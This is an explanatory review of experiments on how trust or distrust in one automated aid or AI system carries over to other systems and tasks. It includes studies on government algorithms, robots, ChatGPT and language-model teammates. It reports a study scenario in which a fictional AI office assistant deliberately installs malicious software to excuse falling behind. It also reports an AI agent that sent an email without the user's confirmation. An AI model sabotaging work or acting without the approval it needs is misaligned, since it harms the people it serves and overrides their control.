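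In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), participants receive this kind of evidence as numbers. The study concerns robots that use one general model for many tasks. In one example, participants learn that the robot's own estimate of its success rate at putting a drink can in a basket is 60%, and that it succeeded seven times out of ten at a similar task, moving an eggplant from a sink to a pot. They then rate their trust before watching the attempt. To isolate the effect of the earlier success, researchers would need to change the record on the similar task while keeping the robot's own estimate the same.

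### Why a failure may count for more than a success

In the milk-plant experiment with two pumps, trust rose slightly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault. If an aid's failures change trust in it more than its successes do, they may also change trust in neighbouring aids more.

This can happen even when people are rational. Someone who expects an aid to work learns little when it does. Suppose an operator's expectation is as strong as if the aid had been right on 19 of 20 earlier occasions. One more success raises the estimate of its reliability from 95% to 95.2%, while one failure lowers it to 90.5%. An operator who expects an aid to be right only once in 20 tries should react the opposite way. A success raises the estimate from 5% to 9.5%, while a failure lowers it only to 4.8%.

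Whether trust or distrust spreads further may therefore depend on what people expected beforehand. Ross describes a 2001 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people had to spot camouflaged soldiers in photographs. Before practicing, participants expected a machine partner to be more accurate than a human one. People with such expectations would find an aid's failures more surprising than its successes. If people expect a machine to fail, its first successes might instead spread trust widely.

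### Averaging, failure-weighting and contrast

Three accounts make different predictions about Ross's pairs. If people average the two aids' records, as in the pooling formula, a strong partner should raise trust in a weak aid as much as a weak partner lowers trust in a strong one. If people give failures more weight, the strong aid should lose more trust than the weak aid gains. If people judge each aid by contrast with its partner, trust should fall for the weak aid and rise for the strong one. The table compares these predictions with the changes in Ross's ratings.

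| | Trust in a weak aid when its partner is strong | Trust in a strong aid when its partner is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging predicts | A rise | An equal fall |
| Failure-weighting predicts | A smaller rise | A larger fall |
| Contrast predicts | A fall | A rise |
| Ross, all groups | +0.44 | −0.23 |
| Ross, robot groups | +0.24 | −0.64 |
| Ross, students who believed the aids were people | +0.90 | +0.56 |

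The combined ratings fit averaging, given how uncertain they are, but the robot ratings look more like failure-weighting. The two changes in the robot ratings add up to 0.88 points. If the weak aid counted double in the average, the rise would be 0.29 and the fall 0.59, which is close to what Ross found. But the standard errors, which show how far off each figure could easily be by chance, are about 0.35 for the rise and 0.25 for the fall, so equal changes of 0.44 would fit nearly as well.

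None of the accounts predicts that trust in both human partners would rise. Averaging could explain the rise in trust in the weak partner, and contrast could explain the rise for the strong partner, but a theory that uses whichever process fits each result can explain almost anything.

The gauge and drone experiments found lower trust in perfect aids, which fits both averaging and failure-weighting but not contrast. Soh and colleagues' results also count against contrast, at least between tasks done by one robot, because success at one task raised trust in the robot on similar tasks instead of making it look worse at them by comparison. The smart home study supports contrast most clearly, though the rise in trust there may have been only a late correction.

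Even with failure-weighting, trust can spread more than distrust. In a pair, a faulty aid that counts double causes more pull-down than pull-up. In a group of eight, however, the seven good aids outweigh one faulty aid even if it counts double. If the faulty aid is 30 points less reliable and the pooling weight is 0.5, trust in each good aid falls by about 3 points and trust in the faulty one rises by about 12. The fall would exceed the rise only if the faulty aid counted for more than the other seven combined. Pull-up could therefore have been the larger effect in the eight-gauge experiment, although the design could not have detected it.

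## Does one AI system's failure lower trust in others?

People who read about a failing algorithm expect more errors from other algorithms than people who read about a failing official expect from other officials. One AI system's misconduct also makes people judge AI systems in general as less moral. The systems in these studies were not part of the same control panel or vehicle, so distrust may spread between systems that share little more than the label "algorithm" or "AI". Nearly all the evidence comes from people who read short scenarios about failures, and none of the studies tested whether one system's success raises trust in others.

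### Errors by government algorithms

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants. In a typical study, participants read that either an algorithm or a person had made serious mistakes while working for a government. One story, based on real events, described an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32 after a recalculation. Participants then rated, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely), how likely another algorithm or another person was to make wrong calculations for Kentucky.

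Participants gave the second algorithm an average of 5.32 and the second person 4.84. A nationally representative sample read a similar story about social security payments and gave averages of 4.81 and 4.30. Across the studies, the gap ranged from about a third of a standard deviation to a full standard deviation. It also appeared among people with a background in technology, and its size did not vary with scores on a 16-question test of AI knowledge.

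These ratings do not show how much the stories reduced trust, because every participant read about a failure. People may already have expected algorithms to handle benefits worse than officials do. In some studies, Longoni and colleagues tried to rule this out by telling everyone that 35 to 40% of benefit calculations are wrong. But that figure covered the whole programme, so participants could still believe that algorithms made more of the errors. The gap was also larger among people who felt uncomfortable with new technology, who may distrust any algorithm whether or not another has failed.

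### Do people think all algorithms are alike?

Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to out-group homogeneity, the tendency to see members of other groups as more alike than members of one's own. Participants rated algorithms as more similar to one another (5.60 out of 7) than people are to one another (4.46). In a mediation analysis, this difference accounted for about 70% of the gap in expected errors.

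A further experiment changed how similar the algorithms seemed. Some participants read in a note that different states used different contractors and that their algorithms had very little in common. With the note, the expected failure rating for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 that participants gave a second person after a similar note.

This is the paper's best evidence of pull-down. If the ratings reflected only a low opinion of algorithms, a note about how the algorithms differ should have changed little. The note may also have reassured people for another reason, such as its mention of specialist contractors. A group that read the note without a story about a failure would have helped separate the two explanations.

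Participants expected even fewer errors when told that an official would make the final decision: 4.30, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm alone. Longoni and colleagues infer that human oversight stops people from treating the system as a member of another group. A simpler explanation is that an official can catch mistakes, so participants could have distrusted the second algorithm just as much and still expected fewer wrong decisions.

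In three studies, people were also less willing to apply for a public service run by an algorithm after reading about another algorithm's failure than to apply for one run by a person after reading about another person's failure. The difference was 0.5 to 1 point on a 7-point scale. In mediation analyses, expected errors accounted for only 24 to 30% of it. Much of the rest could come from a dislike of algorithmic decisions that people already had before the failure.

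### Algorithms that do different jobs

The second algorithm in these stories usually did much the same job as the first. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) studied whether distrust spreads to unrelated algorithms. According to the summary in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), people used several algorithms on prediction tasks, such as forecasting and categorising, and became less willing to use the others after one performed badly.

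Richardson and colleagues attribute the spread to a loss of "human-AI collective efficacy", roughly the belief that people and AI can work well together. A person who loses this belief might stop using an algorithm without concluding that it is inaccurate. In that case, explaining that algorithms differ might do less to prevent the spread than it did in the government stories. They also consider whether the effect depends on divergent thinking, the ability to think of many different ideas. The result comes from a short conference paper, so it needs a fuller test.

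Longoni and colleagues first published their article online in October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT gave many people their first experience of a chatbot. In *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe four experiments, set in different contexts, which suggest that people still generalise more from AI errors than from human ones. The researchers attribute this to a belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes.

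That belief would explain why people expect a faulty system to keep failing, but it explains distrust of a second system only if people also think the two systems share weaknesses. Dai and colleagues' account may therefore add to the similarity account rather than replace it.

### Blame and moral standing

People can blame an algorithm less than a person and still expect other algorithms to repeat its mistake, because judging responsibility for a past failure is different from predicting how reliable a system will be. *When Algorithms Go Bad* (Journal of Marketing, 2021) reports that consumers are more forgiving when an algorithm used in marketing fails than when a person does. Longoni and colleagues attribute this leniency to people holding algorithms less responsible for the harm.

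Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis studied moral judgements in *The AI Double Standard* (2025, first released in December 2024). Participants read about an office assistant, either an AI system or a person, who deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. In the control version, the assistant installed ordinary software following standard procedure. Participants rated how likely the assistant and its wider group were to behave immorally, for example by breaking the law, and how much moral concern each deserved.

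In the first experiment, 720 people judged an unnamed assistant and other assistants of the same kind. In the second, 684 people read about an assistant called Ezal and judged all AIs and all humans. Participants rated immoral behaviour on a scale from 1 to 7, and the table shows how much higher the ratings were after the sabotage than in the control version.

| Who acted | Wider group | Rise for the assistant | Rise for the group |
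|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed chatbot | Chatbot assistants | 1.90 | 1.19 |
| Unnamed person | Human assistants | 2.63 | 0.82 |
| AI called Ezal | All AIs | 2.79 | 1.10 |
| Person called Ezal | All humans | 2.88 | 0.10 |

The control version makes this stronger evidence of spread than the government stories. In the first experiment, the rise did not differ significantly between chatbots and human assistants. In the second, the act changed judgements of all AIs but did not significantly change judgements of all humans. People's average rating of how much moral concern AIs deserve also fell after the sabotage, from 4.28 to 3.65.

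Manoli and colleagues call the difference a double standard because people judged AIs as a group more harshly for one member's act. Even after the sabotage, participants expected less immoral behaviour from AIs (3.61) than from humans (4.15). They may have had more to learn about AIs, since one dishonest AI can change a lot for someone who knows only a few AIs but has met thousands of people.

A rough calculation shows that limited experience with AI could produce the different results for AIs and humans, without any special hostility towards AI. Suppose people judge a group by averaging the new example with those they already know. The rise for all AIs was 39% of the rise for Ezal, as expected if participants already had one or two AIs in mind. For humans the share was about 3%, which corresponds to nearly 30 people. Nobody measured how many examples participants considered.

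These results concern moral standing and expected misconduct, not expected accuracy. Ezal sabotaged the office computers on purpose rather than making a mistake in its work. A person could decide that AIs deserve less respect and still trust them to add up figures. Expecting sabotage would be a good reason to distrust an aid, but Manoli and colleagues did not ask whether participants expected more errors from other AI systems or would use them less.

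### When the observers are AI models

AI systems that work in teams also have to decide how much to check one another. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) tested how language models treat their teammates, so the results are not evidence about people.

In Chen's game, each of four agents knows the answer to one puzzle, and the team escapes when an agent submits all four answers correctly. An agent can spend a coin to see and solve another agent's puzzle. The game eliminates any agent that submits a wrong answer, and eliminates one at random if no agent submits anything. Three agents run on the model under test, while a script controls the fourth agent's answers. Chen measures trust as how much less the model checks when it remembers earlier games than when it does not.

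When the fourth agent was reliable, the four more capable models cut their checking by about 60 to 85%, and two smaller models cut theirs much less. Chen then made the fourth agent give one wrong answer in the first of 11 games. With memory, the share of checks aimed at that agent rose from 7% to 48% for GPT-5.1 and from 3% to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share stayed at about a quarter for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as it would if they checked all four puzzles equally. Chen concludes that the two Claude models responded to the failure by checking the whole team again.

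However, the share of checks aimed at the other puzzles doesn't alone show how often a model checks the teammates that did not fail. Multiplying that share by the model's total checks gives a rough estimate.

| Model | Total checks per game, reliable teammate | Total after one early failure | Checks on other puzzles, reliable teammate | Checks on other puzzles after one early failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
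| GPT-5.1 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.63 | 2.76 | 0.63 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 1.17 | 1.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 1.67 | 1.65 |

By this estimate, Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the largest increase in checks on teammates that had not failed, even though it also targeted the one that had. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no more checking than it did with a reliable teammate, so the fact that it divided its checks evenly is not evidence of pull-down. All these comparisons are uncertain because Chen ran only five series of games with a reliable teammate and ten with each pattern of failure.

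Checking everyone can also be a sensible way to find an error, because a failed submission shows only that at least one of the four answers was wrong. After failures in the first two games, both Claude models did concentrate on the agent that had been wrong, which received 53% of Opus's checks and 57% of Sonnet's. When the failures came in games one and five instead, the shares were only 37% and 24%. Chen suggests that after two failures in a row, a model is more likely to record clearly in its running summary of earlier games that the teammate is unreliable.

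### A shared category or a shared interface?

The aids in the cockpit experiments shared both a category and an interface, so those experiments cannot show which of the two made distrust spread. The studies of AI separate category from interface better. A benefits algorithm in Kentucky does not share an interface with one in Arkansas, and people who read about Ezal changed their moral judgements of AIs they had never used.

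Distrust therefore seems able to spread between systems without a shared interface, at least for moral judgements. Sharing an interface also doesn't seem to be enough to spread it, because operators of the milk plant controlled several machines from one place without extending their distrust of one to the others. The systems' category seems to matter more. The note about different contractors supports this, because it reduced expected errors by making the category seem less uniform. This also fits the earlier evidence that similarity predicts how far distrust spreads.

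Another study by Longoni and colleagues compared algorithms with brands. After an error in unemployment benefits, participants rated the likelihood of a similar failure at 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. Sharing a category with whatever made the error was therefore not enough to make a similar failure seem equally likely. Participants mostly thought that people had made the brand's decisions, which may be why they treated brands much like people.

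The comparison with panels is seriously limited because people who read about Kentucky's algorithm, like the airline passengers, had no record of its performance. Category may have mattered only because they had little other information. No experiment has varied category and interface separately while giving people the same amount of evidence about each system.

The pooling formula from the first section also works poorly for a group as large as "all AI". If one of 1,000 systems is 30 points less reliable than the rest, complete pooling lowers trust in each of the others by only 0.03 points. Moral judgements of AIs changed much more than this, which suggests that people treat one system as a sample of what AI is like instead of averaging it with every other system. If they judge accuracy in the same way, one impressive AI system could also raise trust in systems they have never tried, which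 would be pull-up if those systems were unreliable. However, these studies tested only failures and misconduct.

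## Do people carry trust between tasks given to one AI system?

When one AI system does several kinds of task, people carry some of their trust from each task to the next. In the most direct experiment, people who ended one task 10 points more confident in the system started the next, unrelated task 3 to 4 points more confident. Other studies suggest that trust spreads further between tasks that seem related. People also judge an AI system by how hard a task would be for a person, which can lead them to trust it too much or too little.

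### Three tasks with one AI partner

Biswas and colleagues recruited 240 American adults online for an experiment published in 2026. Each participant did three tasks with the same simulated AI assistant: judging whether sentences were grammatically correct, planning a one-day trip, and answering questions about pictures. The researchers wrote the assistant's answers in advance so that 30% were correct for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for pictures. Each task lasted 10 rounds and came first, second and third equally often.

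Before each task, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely the assistant was to get the next answer right. In every round they either answered themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the assistant's answer and the correct one, and rated the assistant again. They saw its answer whichever option they chose, so people who used it more did not learn more about it. This avoids a problem with the smart-home experiment, where students heard reports only for the rooms they handed over.

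Participants carried some of their trust in the assistant from one task to the next. In the main analysis, if a participant's final estimate of how often the assistant was right was 10 points higher on one task, their starting estimate on the next was predicted to be 3.0 points higher. The figure was 4.3 points in a simpler analysis. By the main estimate, if one person finishes a task believing that the assistant is right 85% of the time and another finishes believing 40%, the first would start the next task about 13 points higher, although neither has seen the assistant attempt it.

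### Did experience with one task change trust in the next?

Some people rate everything an AI system does highly, so their last rating on one task and first rating on the next would both be high even if neither affected the other. The main analysis adjusts for each person's general level of trust, which may be why its estimate is lower than the simpler one. But each participant moved to a new task only twice, so the adjustment is rough.

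Biswas and colleagues also adjusted for AI literacy and for how much people enjoy thinking hard, and the result barely changed. They do not list general readiness to trust automation among these controls, although it strongly predicted starting beliefs. People's starting beliefs were 8.4 points higher for each extra point on its five-point scale.

Better evidence comes from the order of the tasks, which the researchers randomized. When the analysis left out people's earlier ratings, the assistant's actual accuracy on one task predicted their starting belief on the next. Personality cannot explain this, because the order was random. When the analysis included the earlier ratings, actual accuracy added nothing to the prediction, which is what we would expect if experience affects the next task by changing what people believe.

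However, the experiment cannot separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of task type, because the assistant was always worst at grammar and best at pictures. Answering questions about a picture may impress people more than checking a sentence. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to make the assistant good at grammar for some people and bad at it for others.

The results also combine pull-up with pull-down. The analysis fits one straight line to all beliefs, so it assumes that a high rating raises the next one as much as a low rating lowers it. It also covers only the second and third tasks. A study could measure each direction separately by comparing starting beliefs about travel planning in three groups: people who had just seen the assistant do well on pictures, people who had just seen it do badly on grammar, and people who began with travel, who would provide the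 baseline.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated, but that standard is too strict. As with the robot that did several tasks, success at one task can be evidence about how well a system will do another, and participants did not know that the experimenters had set the three accuracy levels independently. The study shows that trust spreads between tasks, but it does not show that people carry over more trust than the evidence justifies.

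### How quickly did feedback correct people's beliefs?

Carry-over would matter less if people quickly learned how good the assistant was at the new task. Biswas and colleagues compared each change in belief with the change that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, would require:

change in belief = (result − current belief) ÷ (strength of the starting belief + number of results seen)

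Here a correct answer counts as 100 and a wrong one as 0. The strength of the starting belief is the number of results that would carry the same weight. The researchers estimated it by asking participants what they would believe if the next answer were right and if it were wrong.

Suppose someone starts at 70 and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen 10 answers. After one wrong answer, Bayes' rule would lower the belief by 70 ÷ 11, or about 6.4 points. On average, participants' beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far, which here would be a drop of about 3.3 points.

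At that rate, trust from an earlier task can last through a whole block of feedback. Suppose the two people who start 13 points apart both hold their beliefs with a strength of 10 and see the same 10 results. Under Bayes' rule, they would end up about 7 points apart. If they moved only half as far, they would still be about 10 points apart.

People may not be quite as slow to learn as this suggests. The comparison depends on their answers to two hypothetical questions, and many of those answers were unusable. The strictest analysis included only 3,430 changes in belief, compared with 6,560 in the one that filled the gaps with assumed values. If participants misjudged how they would react, the calculated Bayesian changes would contain errors, which tend to make the measured rate of learning too low. Still, the estimate stayed between 0.47 and 0.52 in all five versions of the analysis.

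This setting was also unusually good for learning because every round ended by showing the correct answer, as if every task were as easy to check as code.

### From belief to delegation

Participants were more likely to let the assistant answer when they thought it was accurate, and less likely when they felt confident in their own ability. In an analysis that included both, the odds of delegating were about 21% higher for every 10 points of belief in the assistant's accuracy and about 14% lower for every 10 points of self-confidence.

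These figures suggest that carry-over has a modest effect on behaviour. If a person would otherwise delegate half the time, a 13-point rise in belief would increase that to about 56%. This estimate combines two findings, because Biswas and colleagues did not directly test whether the assistant's performance on one task changed delegation on the next.

Beliefs affected delegation most for grammar tasks and least for picture tasks, where people already delegated often. Extra trust may therefore change little when people are already inclined to delegate.

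### Which answers count as evidence about other questions?

The three tasks in that experiment had little in common. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) reports a much larger survey of how people generalise between many kinds of question. Participants first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including mathematics, law, literature and logic puzzles.

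For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. To find pairs that did change people's estimates, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model on the judgements collected so far, then used its predictions to choose most of the later pairs.

The wording of the two questions helped predict when people would change their minds. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions based only on whether the first answer was right scored 0.60. Adding whether both questions came from the same task raised the score to 0.69, and a model given the text of both questions reached 0.81. That model predicted that a wrong answer to a chemistry question would probably change people's beliefs about a question on metabolism, but that a right answer to a question about a television sitcom would not affect their beliefs about basic arithmetic.

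This survey result resembles the finding that people extend trust mainly between similar robot tasks. It and the carry-over that Biswas and colleagues found between unrelated tasks can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because their participants saw 10 answers before moving on and the survey participants saw only one. If 10 answers shift the starting belief for the next task by about 10 points, a single answer might shift it by only 1, and many people would not bother to revise an estimate by so little.

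Wrong answers also seemed to affect people's estimates for other questions more often than right ones did. For random pairs of questions, the trained model gave an average 46% chance that people would change their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. Both figures are probably too high for typical questions, because the researchers deliberately collected pairs that change people's minds. The gap between them still suggests that drops are more common than rises, though it does not show which were larger.

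### Can a more capable model do worse in use?

People choose which questions to give an AI system, so a model's usefulness depends partly on whether they can predict which ones it will answer correctly. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. One can do nothing else, while the other can also do multivariable calculus but not the single-variable calculus that people normally learn first.

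A user might correctly limit the first model to arithmetic and never get a wrong answer. After seeing the second model solve multivariable problems, the same user might trust it with all mathematics. If the user asks equal numbers of questions of each type, a third of the second model's answers will be wrong. The second model is nominally more capable, but its success on hard problems has led the user to trust it on easier ones that it cannot solve, an effect called pull-up.

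Vafa and colleagues tested real models by comparing the models' answers with the beliefs people would probably form after seeing one earlier answer. A model scored well if people would trust it on questions it got right and doubt it on questions it got wrong. They then gave more weight to wrong answers, to represent users who want to be 90% or 99% sure before they use a model. The table shows the scores for four of the eight models; higher scores are better.

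| Model | User wants to be 50% sure | User wants to be 90% sure | User wants to be 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models for the least cautious users and the worst for the most cautious. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence where mistakes are serious. But scores at the 99% level range only from 0.379 to 0.392, and they use beliefs that the trained model predicted rather than beliefs that people reported about GPT-4 or Alpaca.

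The score also does not improve just because a model makes fewer mistakes. At the 99% level, it measures almost entirely how much people would doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong, however few those are. Suppose one model gets 10 questions in 100 wrong and people accept 60% of those wrong answers, while another gets 50 wrong and people accept 55%. The second would score better, but its users would accept about 28 wrong answers, compared with 6 for the first. A more capable model can therefore be safer to use even if its mistakes are harder to predict. It becomes more dangerous only if users respond by giving it many more questions that it cannot answer, as in the calculus example.

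### A map of difficulty learned from people

People may extend trust from hard questions to easy ones because that usually works with other people. Someone who can solve a difficult equation can almost certainly add two numbers. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue that people apply the same reasoning to AI systems, and they call this human projection.

The user first judges how hard a task is for a person, then treats the system's success or failure at it as evidence of one general ability. Success on a hard task suggests high ability, and failure on an easy one suggests low ability. The user then predicts how the system will do on a new task from that estimate and from how hard the new task would be for a person.

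Other evidence supports the idea that people assume an AI system has one general ability. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI agent's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not.

An example with invented numbers shows how the reasoning can fail. Suppose a user has learned that strong students solve 95% of easy problems and 70% of hard ones, while weak students solve 80% and 10%. The user applies these figures to an AI system and at first considers it equally likely to be strong or weak. The table shows what the user should expect after seeing a single answer, according to Bayes' rule.

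| What the user sees | Chance that the system is strong | Expected success on another hard problem | Expected success on another easy problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 40% | 88% |
| Success on a hard problem | 88% | 63% | 93% |
| Success on an easy problem | 54% | 43% | 88% |
| Failure on a hard problem | 25% | 25% | 84% |
| Failure on an easy problem | 20% | 22% | 83% |

Now suppose the system solves 66% of problems, whether they are hard or easy for people. After one success on a hard problem, the user expects it to solve 93% of easy ones, which is 27 points too high. After one failure on an easy problem, the user expects it to solve only 22% of hard ones, which is 44 points too low. Both errors come from using figures for people to predict a system with different strengths, not from a mistake in the calculation.

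People do not have to rely on human difficulty entirely for this to happen. Dreyfuss and Raux allow for partial projection with a weight, λ, between 0 and 1:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

At λ = 0, the user knows which tasks are hard for the system, and at λ = 1, the user assumes they are the same tasks that are hard for people.

### What people expected of ChatGPT

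To test this idea, Dreyfuss and Raux used 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school test. They measured human difficulty as the percentage of adults who got each problem wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems and did about as well on those people found hard as on those they found easy. Dreyfuss and Raux do not claim that newer models perform this way. They mainly wanted to know whether people would expect human difficulty to affect ChatGPT's performance even when it did not.

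People did carry trust between tasks in one experiment, where 911 people predicted ChatGPT's success on 10 problems each and another 222 predicted the success of a randomly chosen person. When a problem was 50 points harder for people, predictions were about 33 points lower for a person and 16 points lower for ChatGPT. Participants expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, overestimating it on easy problems and underestimating it on hard ones.

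Participants then predicted whether ChatGPT would solve a hard problem, saw its answer to a different problem, and revised their prediction. A success raised their trust more if the problem was hard, and a failure lowered it more if the problem was easy. The rise after a success was about 13 points larger for the hardest problems than for the easiest, while the fall after a failure was only about 5 points smaller. In an interview with Zaino in *New Research Highlights the Psychology and Policy of AI and Algorithms*, Raux describes the pattern as an overreaction to both successes on hard problems and mistakes on easy ones.

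The effect was smaller for failures, but the failures are better evidence that people were judging general ability. Participants always predicted whether the system would solve a hard problem, so seeing it solve another hard problem may have raised their trust partly because the two were similar, as in the robot experiments. Similarity cannot explain why their trust fell more after the system failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

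The experiment did not test whether success on a hard problem raises trust on easy ones. Dreyfuss and Raux left easy problems out of this part because people already expected ChatGPT to solve nearly all of them, which left little room for predictions to rise.

### Easy errors by an older kind of aid

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson found the downward effect in 2006, with an automated aid that helped people detect targets. In their first experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the second, it made errors either on difficult trials alone or on both difficult and easy trials, and the errors on easy trials were either misses or false alarms. In both experiments, errors on easy trials lowered people's trust in the aid on difficult ones.

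This is pull-down within a single aid, and it can do the most harm where the aid is most useful. People can detect easy targets themselves and need help mainly with difficult ones. An aid that misses an obvious target may still find hidden targets better than a person can, but its user has learned to doubt it when the target is hidden.

Errors on easy tasks may do more harm partly because people notice more of them, as with the false alarms in the gauge experiments. But when Dreyfuss and Raux told everyone whether ChatGPT's answer was correct, errors on easy tasks still lowered trust more than errors on hard ones.

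### Does practice stop people from misjudging the system?

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether longer experience would correct people's expectations. Their participants chose between an AI system and a person for each of 60 mathematics problems, half of them easy for people and half hard. The AI system solved 66% of each kind, while people solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones. Participants saw whether each choice led to a correct answer, and at the end they decided who should solve 10 more problems of each kind. The best choice was to use the AI system only for the hard ones.

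Some participants worked with an AI system called Morgan, which had a human-like logo and typed out its answers. Others worked with the same system described as a "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% gave the system both kinds of problem and 55% made the best choice. In the black-box group, the figures were 15% and 73%.

Dreyfuss and Raux interpret this as evidence that human-like features increase projection. The black-box description also lowered people's expectations of the system, which could have made them less willing to use it for everything. The difference in full use remained after the researchers adjusted for those expectations, but the Morgan group had only 59 people and the other had 58.

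In an earlier, larger sample of 309 people, the black-box description again reduced the share who used the AI system for everything, but it did not increase the share who made the best choice. The researchers think many participants had misjudged which problems were hard for people. For the second sample, they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school".

In the model, someone who projects human difficulty completely never settles on using AI for only one kind of problem. If the system beats people on hard problems, that person concludes that it is more able and must beat them on easy ones too. Yet more than half of participants did use AI for only one kind of problem, even with Morgan. These participants therefore either projected only in part or learned from 60 rounds of feedback that success on one kind of problem did not guarantee success on the other.

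Trusting the system too widely also did little harm here. Someone who used it for all 10 easy problems could expect 6.6 correct answers instead of 7.8. This mistake would matter more where the system was much worse than a person, or where nobody checked its answers.

### Mistakes that no person would make

People may also judge an AI system by whether its mistakes are ones a person could make. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. They showed 905 parents and expectant parents examples of useless answers. Some were close to the question, such as telling someone who asked which car seat to buy where to install it. Others were further from the question, such as advice on brands of baby food.

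Other parents had rated the stranger answers and the more understandable mistakes as equally useless, but the stranger answers reduced trust by about 75% more. Of the participants who saw the stranger answers, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot instead of parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable mistakes. Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second went on to use the chatbot, or roughly 6 and 15 people, so the effect on later use is much less certain.

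This is an example of pull-down, in which a few odd answers lowered trust in Dewey's answers to parenting questions in general. Dewey answered a large majority of questions usefully, so a strange mistake was a poor guide to its overall quality. The finding does not show that the same mistake would lower trust in Dewey's advice about law or money.

A later paper, *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), found a similar kind of projection when people predicted the choices GPT-4o would make on someone's behalf. Their average predictions were closer to the choices other people made than to GPT-4o's own. The experiment didn't test predictions of accuracy, but it suggests that people use human behaviour to predict an AI system's preferences as well as which tasks will be difficult for it.

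### One level of trust or several?

A small study seems to contradict the idea that trust carries over between tasks. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science students to use OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files, browse the web and send emails. The students completed five tasks and rated each one from 1 to 5. The table gives their average ratings.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to approve actions first |
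|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Writing and sending an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Comparing internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Planning a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Checking an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people adjust their trust to each task instead of holding one level for the agent. But average trust was almost the same for four of the five tasks, between 3.80 and 3.95. The exception was the email task, which students also thought had gone least well.

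Different ratings for different tasks would not rule out carry-over. A student could trust an agent less with emails than with schedules, and still trust it more with both after seeing it find a file. To test for carry-over, the researchers would have had to make the agent succeed at the first task for some students and fail for others.

The study does show that trusting an agent's ability is different from letting it act. All 20 students objected that the agent sent the email without asking them to confirm, even though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that beliefs about competence may carry over between tasks, while people decide separately how much freedom to give the agent on each one. Someone impressed by an agent's file searches may therefore come to trust its judgement without allowing it to send emails. The agent needs no such permission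 to give advice, and the students trusted its comparison of internship offers slightly more than any of its other work.

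## What follows for AI trusted with code and mathematics and then asked for advice?

People who see an AI system succeed at code or mathematics will probably expect somewhat better advice from it on medicine, policy or strategy. If they later see it fail at code, they will probably trust its advice less, even if the advice is sound. Both predictions are based on experiments with other machines and tasks. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied how well an AI system coded and then measured how much the people who saw its coding trusted its advice.

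### Why can users check code sooner than advice?

General-purpose AI systems have become strong at writing code and at mathematics, where users can often check the results quickly and easily. A faulty program may stop with an error message within seconds, and a user can test the solution to an equation by substituting it back in. A wrong diagnosis, though, may take weeks to come to light. The effects of a policy or a business strategy can take years to appear, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

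Even when users see how advice turned out, the outcome may tell them little about whether the advice was good. Suppose a user thinks there is a 70% chance that a program is correct. If correct programs pass the user's test 99% of the time and faulty ones pass 5% of the time, a pass raises that chance to about 98%. Suppose the user also thinks there is a 70% chance that some medical advice about a minor illness is good. If 90% of patients recover within a month on good advice and 80% recover on bad advice, a recovery raises that chance to only about 72%. These numbers are invented, but many illnesses do clear up whatever the patient does.

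*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (Bouyzourn and Birch, 2025) quotes a student who trusted ChatGPT to fix errors in code because "either it gets it right or I still have the bug". He would not use it for anything important to his life.

Pochampally and colleagues cite research by Virk and Liu in which non-programmers often missed critical flaws in AI-generated code analyses, even after being warned that AI makes mistakes. Code that only seems to work could therefore raise these users' trust in the AI's advice as much as code that does work.

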